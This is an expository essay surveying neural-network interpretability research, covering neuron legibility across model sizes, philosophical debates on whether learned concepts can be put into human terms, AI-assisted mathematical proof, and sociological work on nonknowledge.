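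Cammarata now blames flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer then became easy to interpret. He thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report.

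He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a small network, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network would have separate neurons for particular kinds. On this account, a bigger network has more neurons to read, but each stands for something more specific, contrary to the usual expectation that concepts overlap more within neurons as networks grow.

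The essay gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

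These figures depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy" and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Without knowing this history, a reader might count two unrelated jobs instead of one. But this reasoning is risky, because a determined reader can think of a link between almost any two things. Cammarata says the percentages shift with the threshold for weak activations and with what the rater regards as one thing, and he warns against relying on any single score.

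In a 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard have all changed since then, so the increase from 1.7% to 90% does not show how model size affects interpretability.

Two later studies support parts of his case in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for an unrelated question about the Bible. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

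The other study is a companion to the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, activate each neuron and which parts use its output. They found that most neurons had only one kind of role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they accept that some have several unrelated roles. Cammarata is a co-author, so this is not independent confirmation. The study also covers only one model, so it cannot show how readability changes with size.

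There is evidence on the other side too. *DUNE* (2026) describes neurons in a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters that are hard to capture in one description. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. These examples don't show that small models are messier than large ones, because they are a few neurons chosen as illustrations. *DUNE* also judged them by the texts that activate them, and the "John" neuron would look just as muddled by that standard.

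All these studies also need a comparison with untrained networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers tested many places without correcting for chance results. Méloux and colleagues warn that common interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

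Larger networks give researchers more chances to find meaning in a neuron by mistake. If a test wrongly finds meaning in one neuron out of a thousand, it will produce about 37 false discoveries in a network with 37,000 neurons and about 1,300 in one with 1.3 million. Unless researchers correct for this, a large network may seem full of meaningful neurons partly because so many were tested.

### How many neurons there are to read

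Even if every neuron had one clear job, someone would still have to interpret them all. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply to Goodfire by a group writing as inneratom-ai, comes closest to measuring how this work grows. It builds on an experiment by Tigges and colleagues, who kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. Setting the least active 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

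That result comes from a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. The 92.2% covers only the neurons in the chosen experts. Another expert is used for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it unchanged. When inneratom-ai also counted that expert's neurons, the share of neurons kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%.

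Inneratom-ai then fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
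|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Studying the neurons behind a single token, at one neuron a minute day and night, would take about ten days in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 200 days in the largest. By this measure larger models are harder to interpret, though the work grows more slowly than the parameter count. A report can describe models as becoming cleaner or messier with size, depending on whether it gives the share of neurons behind a token or their number.

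A model could lose several abilities and still stay within the measure's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss, because in the earlier example learning arithmetic changed the loss by only about 0.25%. A stricter limit would mean keeping more neurons. The study also does not measure whether the neurons it counts are readable. Its authors plan to test Cammarata's 90% figure separately.

They did find a reason for caution about neurons in mixture-of-experts models. These neurons look selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But a component called the router sorts the tokens before an expert receives them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

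Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than the model needs to write a token as well as it does with all of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for small groups of neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. A program ran ten million prompts through the model, recorded which neurons influenced each prediction, and linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an".

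The researchers removed the six neurons in this group and measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The median divergence was 4.99. If the model had been certain of one word, a change of that size would lower the word's probability from 100% to about 0.7%. They then kept the six neurons, along with four that are always active, and removed all the others in those six layers. The median divergence was only 0.053, which would lower the same word's probability to about 95%.

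Choosing a word that fits after "an" is about the simplest behaviour a language model has, so six neurons may not be enough to explain others. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them, but there were more to examine.

### Whether AI systems can do the reading

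A million neurons are too many for people to examine by hand, so interpreting larger models depends largely on whether AI systems can do it. In a 2023 OpenAI project, one language model described what activates each neuron in the older model GPT-2, and the researchers checked how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the descriptions failed for the vast majority of neurons but worked well for more than 1,000, with a correlation of at least 0.8 between predicted and actual activity, where 1 would be perfect.

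The same survey describes another automated method from 2023, which lists the word sequences that activate a neuron. Its results were good in a network's early layers and gradually worse in later ones. Larger models usually have more layers, so a method with this weakness might do worse on them even if neurons at the same depth were equally easy to interpret.

A year later, describing neurons had become much cheaper. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote them, and on automated tests they were about as good as a human expert's. So for a model of that size, the number of neurons is no longer an obstacle to describing them all. But the descriptions can be incomplete. The one for the "John" neuron does not mention John, because it covers what activates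 the neuron but not how the neuron affects the output.

Automated scores can hide such gaps. In the *DUNE* study, one neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description scored 0.93 on an automated test, the highest of the three neurons shown. Someone using that score to count readable neurons would have rated this one among the clearest.

Tigges and colleagues went further and had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. Given the description, a second AI model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than finding those passages when they are rare. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of a thousand, and the model is right about 95% of passages of either kind. Out of 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick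 out 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

Their other tests are more convincing because they measure the network's response and don't rely on one AI model's rating of another's writing. Given only a description of a neuron, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the description were wrong. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.

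Like a list of features, a million correct descriptions of single neurons would not explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer. This may be why estimates of progress differ so much. In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that have one main job, so both figures could be roughly right. The report does not explain how Hilton arrived at his figure. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University dismisses the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier.

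Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a good reason to want other groups to repeat the findings, though it doesn't suggest that the findings are wrong.

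Outside researchers can repeat interpretability work only on models whose weights are public. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret, but thinks it reasonable to expect that at least some would.

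## Whether what a network has learned can be put into human terms

Researchers who label a neuron or a feature assume that some phrase in a human language fits it. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi (2021) doubts this in *Beyond Human*, arguing that deep learning networks form abstractions with no counterpart in human thought, so explaining a network takes more than translating its contents into words. If she is right, better tools for finding features would not be enough to explain a network, because people might have no concepts for what the tools find.

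### Fazi's argument

Fazi's leading example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. DeepMind described it as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". She takes this seriously but prefers to call the program's intelligence non-human rather than superhuman, because it played differently from even an extremely good human player.

A simpler example is a network that learns to recognise a handwritten zero. A person might describe a zero as an upright oval. The network receives thousands of scans, each a grid of numbers showing how light or dark the pixels are, and training determines which patterns it will respond to. Fazi writes that a person would not, and could not, have formed the resulting representations.

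Fazi's argument depends mostly on the words "could not", and her reason for them is general. She thinks people can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and that a person and a program have none. She therefore calls their abstractions incommensurable, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them.

This reasoning treats an explanation as a message from the network to a person, but most scientific explanations are not messages from the thing they explain. A geologist can explain a volcano without sharing any experience with it. Nanda and colleagues shared no experience with the small transformer that adds numbers by turning them into angles, and they still worked out its method. Fazi could fairly reply that they succeeded because mathematicians already had the concepts of sine and cosine, but then the question becomes whether people have, or can acquire,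 the concepts they need.

Fazi also describes the problem as more permanent in some places than in others. She writes that no adequate human representations of these procedures exist "at present", so later research could produce them. At the end of the article she raises, without settling, the more drastic possibility that researchers who open the black box will find nothing to translate because no human representation was ever possible.

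### What "incommensurable" has meant

The word comes from Greek mathematics. Two lengths are incommensurable if no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The classic case is the side and the diagonal of a square. If a unit fitted q times into the side and p times into the diagonal, Pythagoras's theorem would give

p² = 2q²

But 2 appears an even number of times among the prime factors of p² and an odd number of times among those of 2q², so there is no such unit.

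Mathematicians nevertheless know exactly how the two lengths are related, because a square drawn on the diagonal has twice the area of the original. They can also approximate the ratio as closely as they like. If the side is 70 units long, the diagonal is about 98.995. So people can understand how two incommensurable lengths are related, even though no ratio of whole numbers expresses the relation exactly.

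In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend independently applied the word "incommensurable" to successive scientific theories. As Fazi explains, Kuhn thought that scientists before and after a major change in theory do not share a vocabulary, methods, perceptions or ways of classifying things. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, held that burning wood gives off a substance called phlogiston. No modern term can replace that word in everything they wrote, because modern chemistry classifies substances differently.

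Critics accused Kuhn and Feyerabend of making science irrational. Both answered that scientists can still compare incommensurable theories, though with more difficulty than earlier philosophers had assumed. Kuhn also distinguished translation from interpretation. A historian who can't translate "phlogiston" can still learn to use the word as chemists once did, and teach others to do the same.

Fazi uses this distinction to argue against projects that aim to translate a network's workings for its users, such as the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. But the distinction also limits what she can conclude, because people may be able to learn a network's concepts if those concepts are incommensurable with human ones only in Kuhn's sense. Fazi says that her long-term aim is a more radical notion of incommensurability than Kuhn's or Feyerabend's, but she does not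 yet give an argument in the article that rules out learning.

The comparison with old theories also fails in two ways. A network is harder to interpret because it is only a list of numbers, whereas the chemists left books that used their terms in sentences. But researchers routinely use ablation and patching to remove or replace part of a network and see how its output changes, while a historian can't remove one of a chemist's beliefs to see which conclusions change.

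### Hill's white box

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, reaches a similar view of networks in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, from nearly the opposite starting point. Hill was answering the engineer Matt Welsh's statement that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work".

People are puzzled when a network that recognises dogs has no nodes for a wet nose, ears or fur, but Hill asks why it should have them. People may not recognise dogs by those features themselves. They may go by the gait or the tilt of the head without being able to say so. The features people find obvious also may not be the ones that matter in nature. For centuries Europeans explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and Hill remarks that everyone would be very surprised to find nodes for those in a network.

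Hill concludes that a network is a "complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box" rather than a black box. Engineers know exactly how it works, and it seems mysterious only when they try and fail to force the results into familiar concepts.

Hill and Fazi agree that nobody should expect a network to contain human concepts. Fazi thinks a network contains its own abstractions, which are opaque to people, and that philosophers need a new theory of knowledge to deal with them. Hill disagrees and thinks there is no hidden content. The weights and connections are all there in the working program, and in Hill's view it is a mistake to want more from them.

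Hill is right that the lack of a "wet nose" node is not mysterious. But the white box is only the list of numbers, and few people could tell how even the "exclusive or" network works from its nine numbers. So there is more to know about a network than its weights, even if everything else follows from them.

The accidental associations that image classifiers learn between a subject and its background suggest that what a network has learned can be put into human terms, although Hill also cites them as evidence that classifiers are detached from human concepts. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan mentions a classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs. People didn't expect the network to use snow, but they understood the explanation once they heard it.

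Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a network's concepts match human ones. Concepts that don't match at first may match later, because people can learn new ones. Chess is a good test case because people have written about it for centuries and programs have long played it better than humans do.

### Human concepts in chess programs

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. A second method, which did not start from human labels, also found several patterns that people could interpret. These findings suggest that a network and people can have abstractions in common without shared experience. As with any probe, the first result shows that the activations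 contain the information, not that the program uses it.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a different program, a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers, for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (protected squares deep in the opponent's territory). Their probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65% by the fifteenth. Guessing would score 50% if half the positions contained the concept. The team concludes that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

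A more ordinary explanation is that a layer near the output needs to keep only what helps to choose the move. The hidden units of the "exclusive or" network likewise discard which of the two inputs is on, and its method is not alien. A falling score shows that a human concept has become harder to find, but not whether something incomprehensible has replaced it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the model on 240 positions they built for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces so that players can't rely on memorised openings. They report that accuracy dropped by 10 to 20%, and take this as a sign that the model memorises patterns rather than grasping principles. But their figures show a smaller drop for the best of their three methods, between 4 and 11 percentage points depending on the concept.

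### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A program may use concepts that people lack as well as ones they share. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, investigated whether people can learn the concepts they lack. Their co-author Been Kim, of Google DeepMind, has worked for years on explaining networks through concepts.

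AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The team compared the line of play it chose with lines it rejected, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then looked for a direction in the space of activations that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step, using as few units as possible. Each such direction was a candidate concept. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1 in the chosen line, and 1 and 2 in a rejected one. The direction (1, 0) gives the lines scores of 3 and 1, so the first unit alone separates them.

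Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them in two ways:

- They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and trained it on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept if this student then did better on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

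About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The second filter compares only games, so it would not detect an idea that a grandmaster knows well but has never had occasion to play.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

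| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this mix of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper suggests.

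One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square, as the textbooks advise. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which several moves later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. After training on this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from none out of four to two out of four. In another puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster called a move "useful" but the follow-up it prepared "not natural".

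Every part of this plan has a name in ordinary chess: a provoked weakness, an exposed king, a sacrifice. The combination and the kind of position in which it works were new. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and that their descriptions may not capture the concept fully. The players thus got better at applying a concept that nobody, including the researchers who extracted it, could put neatly into words. Kuhn's historian learns an untranslatable term in much the same way, from examples of its use.

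That counts against the stronger version of Fazi's thesis, but the study is too small to refute it, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Its most serious gap is the lack of a control group. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned more from illustrative positions than from random ones, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison. The players may have improved only because they learned to look for odd-looking moves, or because the second set of puzzles was easier. The team thinks the first explanation is less likely for players of this strength, who search for unusual ideas all the time.

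The team looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, then discarded nearly all of them because a weaker network either could not learn them or already had them. The experiment could therefore show that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but not how much of the rest is beyond them.

### Physics has no puzzle book

Grandmasters and AlphaZero also have much in common despite their different histories. Both play to win under the same rules, and an expert can check a suggested move by playing on. The physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen worries about fields where checking is harder. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, reports that Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics,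 probably quite soon, that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

Krenn doesn't think it is inevitable, and suggests that new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. But according to the extract, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A chess player who has picked up AlphaZero's style will win more games even without being able to describe it, but a physicist who couldn't explain a method would have trouble writing the paper, because colleagues expect that explanation.

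### Understanding the world through an opaque network

Krenn's worry is about understanding nature, and Sullivan argues that a scientist could use a network to understand nature without understanding the network itself. She thinks "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent, is mostly what limits scientists.

She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of people live on a grid, and anyone with fewer than 30% of their neighbours of their own kind moves to the nearest free square. A person with eight neighbours is therefore content if three are of their own kind. Even this mild preference produces a sharply segregated board. It makes no difference whether the model is run on a computer or with coins on a chequerboard. The model shows how segregation could arise without institutional racism. Finding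 out whether it did arise that way in a real city requires evidence about why people there move, which researchers began to collect only years later.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | Task | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Identify skin cancer from photographs of moles | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
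| Deep Patient | Predict 78 conditions from medical records | Partial |
| Face classifier | Guess sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak |

The melanoma network can help doctors understand why a mole needs a biopsy. Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 people, predicted illness more accurately than competing methods but did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient had the test is not very informative. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions, not only on the disease. The face classifier, given five pictures of each man, identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time. Its developers took this to support a theory about hormones before birth, although they noted that the classifier also responded to grooming and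 styles of photograph. The three networks are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that something else must explain why people learn so much more from the melanoma network than from the face classifier.

The comparison shows that opacity alone doesn't decide the matter. Opacity can still be a problem, because scientists often need to know what a network responds to before they can tell whether the link is sound. Nobody could have objected to the wolf classifier, for example, without knowing that it relied on snow. Sullivan allows for this by requiring that a network not be a black box "at the highest level", and uses saliency maps to meet the requirement. But Søgaard and Rudin have pointed out that these maps are not very reliable.

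Claus Beisbart answers Sullivan in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* by setting out what it takes to understand why something happened. A scientist needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and must accept it, have good grounds for accepting it, and be able to use it to reason about changed conditions.

Beisbart applies these conditions to networks that forecast the weather. Such a forecast can be written as an argument with two premises. The first gives today's measurements, and the second is that tomorrow's weather depends on them in whatever way the network computes. The conclusion follows, but the second premise includes no law of nature, cause or mechanism. A conventional weather simulation contains the equations of fluid flow because programmers put them there. A network might contain something equivalent, but a scientist who has only trained and run it doesn't know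 whether it does. The scientist can believe that the network contains the right explanation without knowing what that explanation is, much as someone can believe that Berta knows where the party is without knowing the location themselves.

In one case, researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets, searched for a formula that matched its inner values, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart is not very impressed. He calls the result "explanation in, explanation out" because the researchers had built two of Newton's other laws into the design. The case still suggests that a network could come to meet his conditions if someone found out what it computes.

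The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Beisbart accepts that scientists can gain understanding by using a network's results as clues in a longer investigation, which is most of what Sullivan's examples require. Opacity is an obstacle when the explanation is supposed to come from inside the network, as it would in Krenn's physics, but it matters much less when scientists supply the explanation themselves.

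### Discovery, proof and the Riemann hypothesis

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes a case of the second kind. Philosophers of science traditionally separate the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they defend them. Duede argues that opacity is a problem only in the context of justification, when scientists offer a network's output as a finding in its own right.

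In the case from knot theory, mathematicians suspected a connection between two ways of describing a knot, one geometric and one algebraic, but didn't know what form it took. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a connection probably existed. They then measured how strongly the prediction depended on each geometric quantity, and three stood out. They used these three to construct a new quantity, the "natural slope", and a conjecture relating it to the signature. They did not rely on the network's accuracy to justify the result.

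Duede slightly overstates the case by calling the network fully opaque. Measuring which inputs mattered was a modest form of interpretability, and without it the mathematicians would have had many more inputs to consider. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that discovery and justification are often intertwined, since scientists have to judge when a model's outputs are reliable enough to guide further work. This is more of a problem in the laboratory, where following a bad lead can waste months, than in mathematics, where a proof eventually establishes whether a result is true.

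On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

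Reading 17 million lines at one a second, day and night, would take more than six months, so no one could have read the whole proof before it was certified. People have to check that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program is sound, and the computer checks the rest. Anyone can therefore know that the hypothesis is true without understanding any of the argument.

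Understanding the proof means being able to say which ideas make it work, where it would fail if one of its assumptions were false, and whether the same approach would solve other problems. Certifying that the proof is correct doesn't provide any of this. Mathematicians have a far better chance of studying a later version with 76,000 lines, which would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed this version too. Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Even a mathematician who understood every line of the proof would not learn from it how the network inside Claude produced its part, because the proof's steps are different from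 those of the network's computation.

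## Nonknowledge in sociology and media theory

A mathematician can rely on the computer-checked proof of the four color theorem without having read it, and most people who use a chatbot know little about the network behind it. Sociologists and media theorists study such ignorance in its own right, asking who produces it, who gains from it and whether anybody wants to end it. Many of them call it nonknowledge and treat it as something people produce, maintain or use, and not only as a gap to fill.

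### Kinds of nonknowledge

The sociologist Peter Wehling's *Why Science Does Not Know* describes how scholars came to doubt, during the twentieth century, the traditional view that ignorance is simply what scientists have not found out yet. In 1935 the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck argued that training in a "thought style" enables scientists to see some things but makes them unable to see whatever does not fit. Wehling's main example of the danger is chlorofluorocarbons, gases that chemists first made in the late 1920s and valued for their stability. Some risk assessment preceded mass production, but nobody considered that the gases might rise to the stratosphere, break up and destroy ozone.

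The environmental sociologist Matthias Groß, in *Don't mind the knowledge gap*, calls this kind of unknown "non-knowledge" and notes that people can recognise it only in retrospect. It can later become a recognised gap, and then knowledge. *The unknown in process*, an earlier article on such concepts, criticises classifications that ignore these connections. Grokking, the sudden late improvement of some networks, went through all three stages. At first nobody suspected it could happen, then it puzzled researchers, and later they largely explained it for one small network.

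Groß also asks whether people can turn their nonknowledge into knowledge within a given time. After an anonymous terror threat, the organisers of a football match have to decide whether to cancel it without knowing whether the threat is real. People could find that out, but not before kick-off. In the 1870s, the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond made a much stronger claim about such things as matter and consciousness: "Ignoramus, ignorabimus", Latin for "we do not know and we shall not know". Anyone who calls neural networks unknowable in principle is making the same kind of claim.

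Ignorance can also be useful. Groß points out that medicine recognises a right not to know, which protects patients from learning their risk of an incurable disease. The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies strategic ignorance, which she described to New Humanist as the ability "to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. McGoey (2012) argues in *The logic of strategic ignorance* that ignorance helps people and institutions to command resources and to deny liability after a crisis. Her example is the US licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure.

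McGoey's idea is hard to test because, as she says, nobody detects the most successful cases. Someone who accuses a company of strategic ignorance therefore needs evidence that it chose not to know, such as a record of managers turning down a test because they feared the result. Showing that the company benefited from its ignorance isn't enough.

Some ignorance persists because nobody funds the research that would remove it. The sociologists David Hess and Scott Frickel use the term "undone science" for research that civil society groups want but that remains unfunded or incomplete. Similarly, outside researchers cannot try interpretability methods on the leading companies' models when the weights are secret.

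### Beer's thesis

David Beer, a sociologist at the University of York, applies the idea of nonknowledge to neural networks. In *The suspension of the will to know* (2022), he traces his interest to a remark in the *Financial Times* that these systems cannot be fully explained. He also draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote that confidence depends on a balance between what people know and don't know, and that this balance changes from one period to another.

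*The Presences of Nonknowledge* (Beer, 2023), a chapter of a book on algorithmic thinking, begins with a prediction made in 1994 by the Nobel Prize-winning scientist Leon Cooper. Cooper expected the twenty-first century to be the century of intelligent machines, which would help people solve problems "beyond the capacity of our minds". Ural (2023), reviewing the book in *David Beer, The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking*, writes that Beer takes the word "nonknowledge" from the French writer Georges Bataille. Beer argues that engineers design deep learning to need as little human intervention as possible, and that this makes its decisions mysterious. He thinks a will to automate is replacing what the philosopher Michel Foucault called the "will to know".

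His 2023 essay in The Conversation sets out the historical case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who built early neural networks did not understand how their own machines worked.
2. They modelled the machines on the brain, which nobody could explain either.
3. Later engineers added more and more layers, which put more distance between input and output.
4. Mystery came to be prized, so that the more opaque a system is, the more advanced people think it is.
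5. So the greater the impact of AI on people's lives, the less they are likely to understand how or why it has that impact.

Beer says that growing complexity and companies' control of their intellectual property are only "part of" why people have trouble explaining neural networks. He gives more weight to the designers' aims, which he thinks include an "embedded interest in 'unknowability'". On this view, people would still have trouble explaining the networks even if they stopped growing.

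### What the pioneers did not understand

The first premise rests mainly on two interviews. In 1956 the mathematician Jack Cowan visited Wilfred Taylor in London. Taylor had spent several years building a learning machine out of analogue circuits, and it seemed able to form associations and retrieve them. He could not explain to Cowan how it worked, and Cowan concluded that Taylor "didn't really understand himself what was going on". The psychologist David Rumelhart similarly recalled that he and Jay McClelland spent "hours and hours and hours" tinkering with the models they built, but did not understand why the models worked or failed, or "what was critical about them".

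Both men were speaking years after the events. Rumelhart is the better witness because he was talking about his own work, while Cowan was describing someone else's state of mind. The premise is probably true of Rumelhart, but he was describing a stage in his research, and researchers now use ablation to study the questions he could not answer.

Researchers have also explained simple associative memories. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield analysed a network in which every unit has the value +1 or −1. To store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), an engineer gives each pair of units a weight of +1 if they match in the pattern and −1 if they differ. Suppose the network starts with its first unit wrong, at (−1, +1, −1, −1). Each unit multiplies the other units' values by its weights, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. For the first unit, this gives

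1·1 + (−1)·(−1) + (−1)·(−1) = 3

so the unit switches to +1. The totals for the other three are 1, −1 and −1, so they stay as they are. The network has recovered the whole pattern from a damaged copy, and it is easy to see how. Taylor's machine may have worked differently, but his confusion did not mean that such memories would always be mysterious.

Other kinds of software, not only neural networks, can baffle the people who build them. Eurozine quotes a 1987 discussion in *Der Spiegel* in which the moderator, Michael Haller, said of software in general that complex operations were often impenetrable "even to the programmers who wrote the program".

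### The brain and the layers

Beer shows that the pioneers thought about the brain constantly and knew how little they understood it. James Anderson, who had worked on networks for years, said in 1998 that the major discovery of brain research seemed to be that "we really don't know what is going on". But engineers cannot build a part without specifying what it does, so they could not copy what nobody understood about the brain. Instead, they copied simple units that add up weighted signals, like those in the nine-parameter network for "exclusive or".

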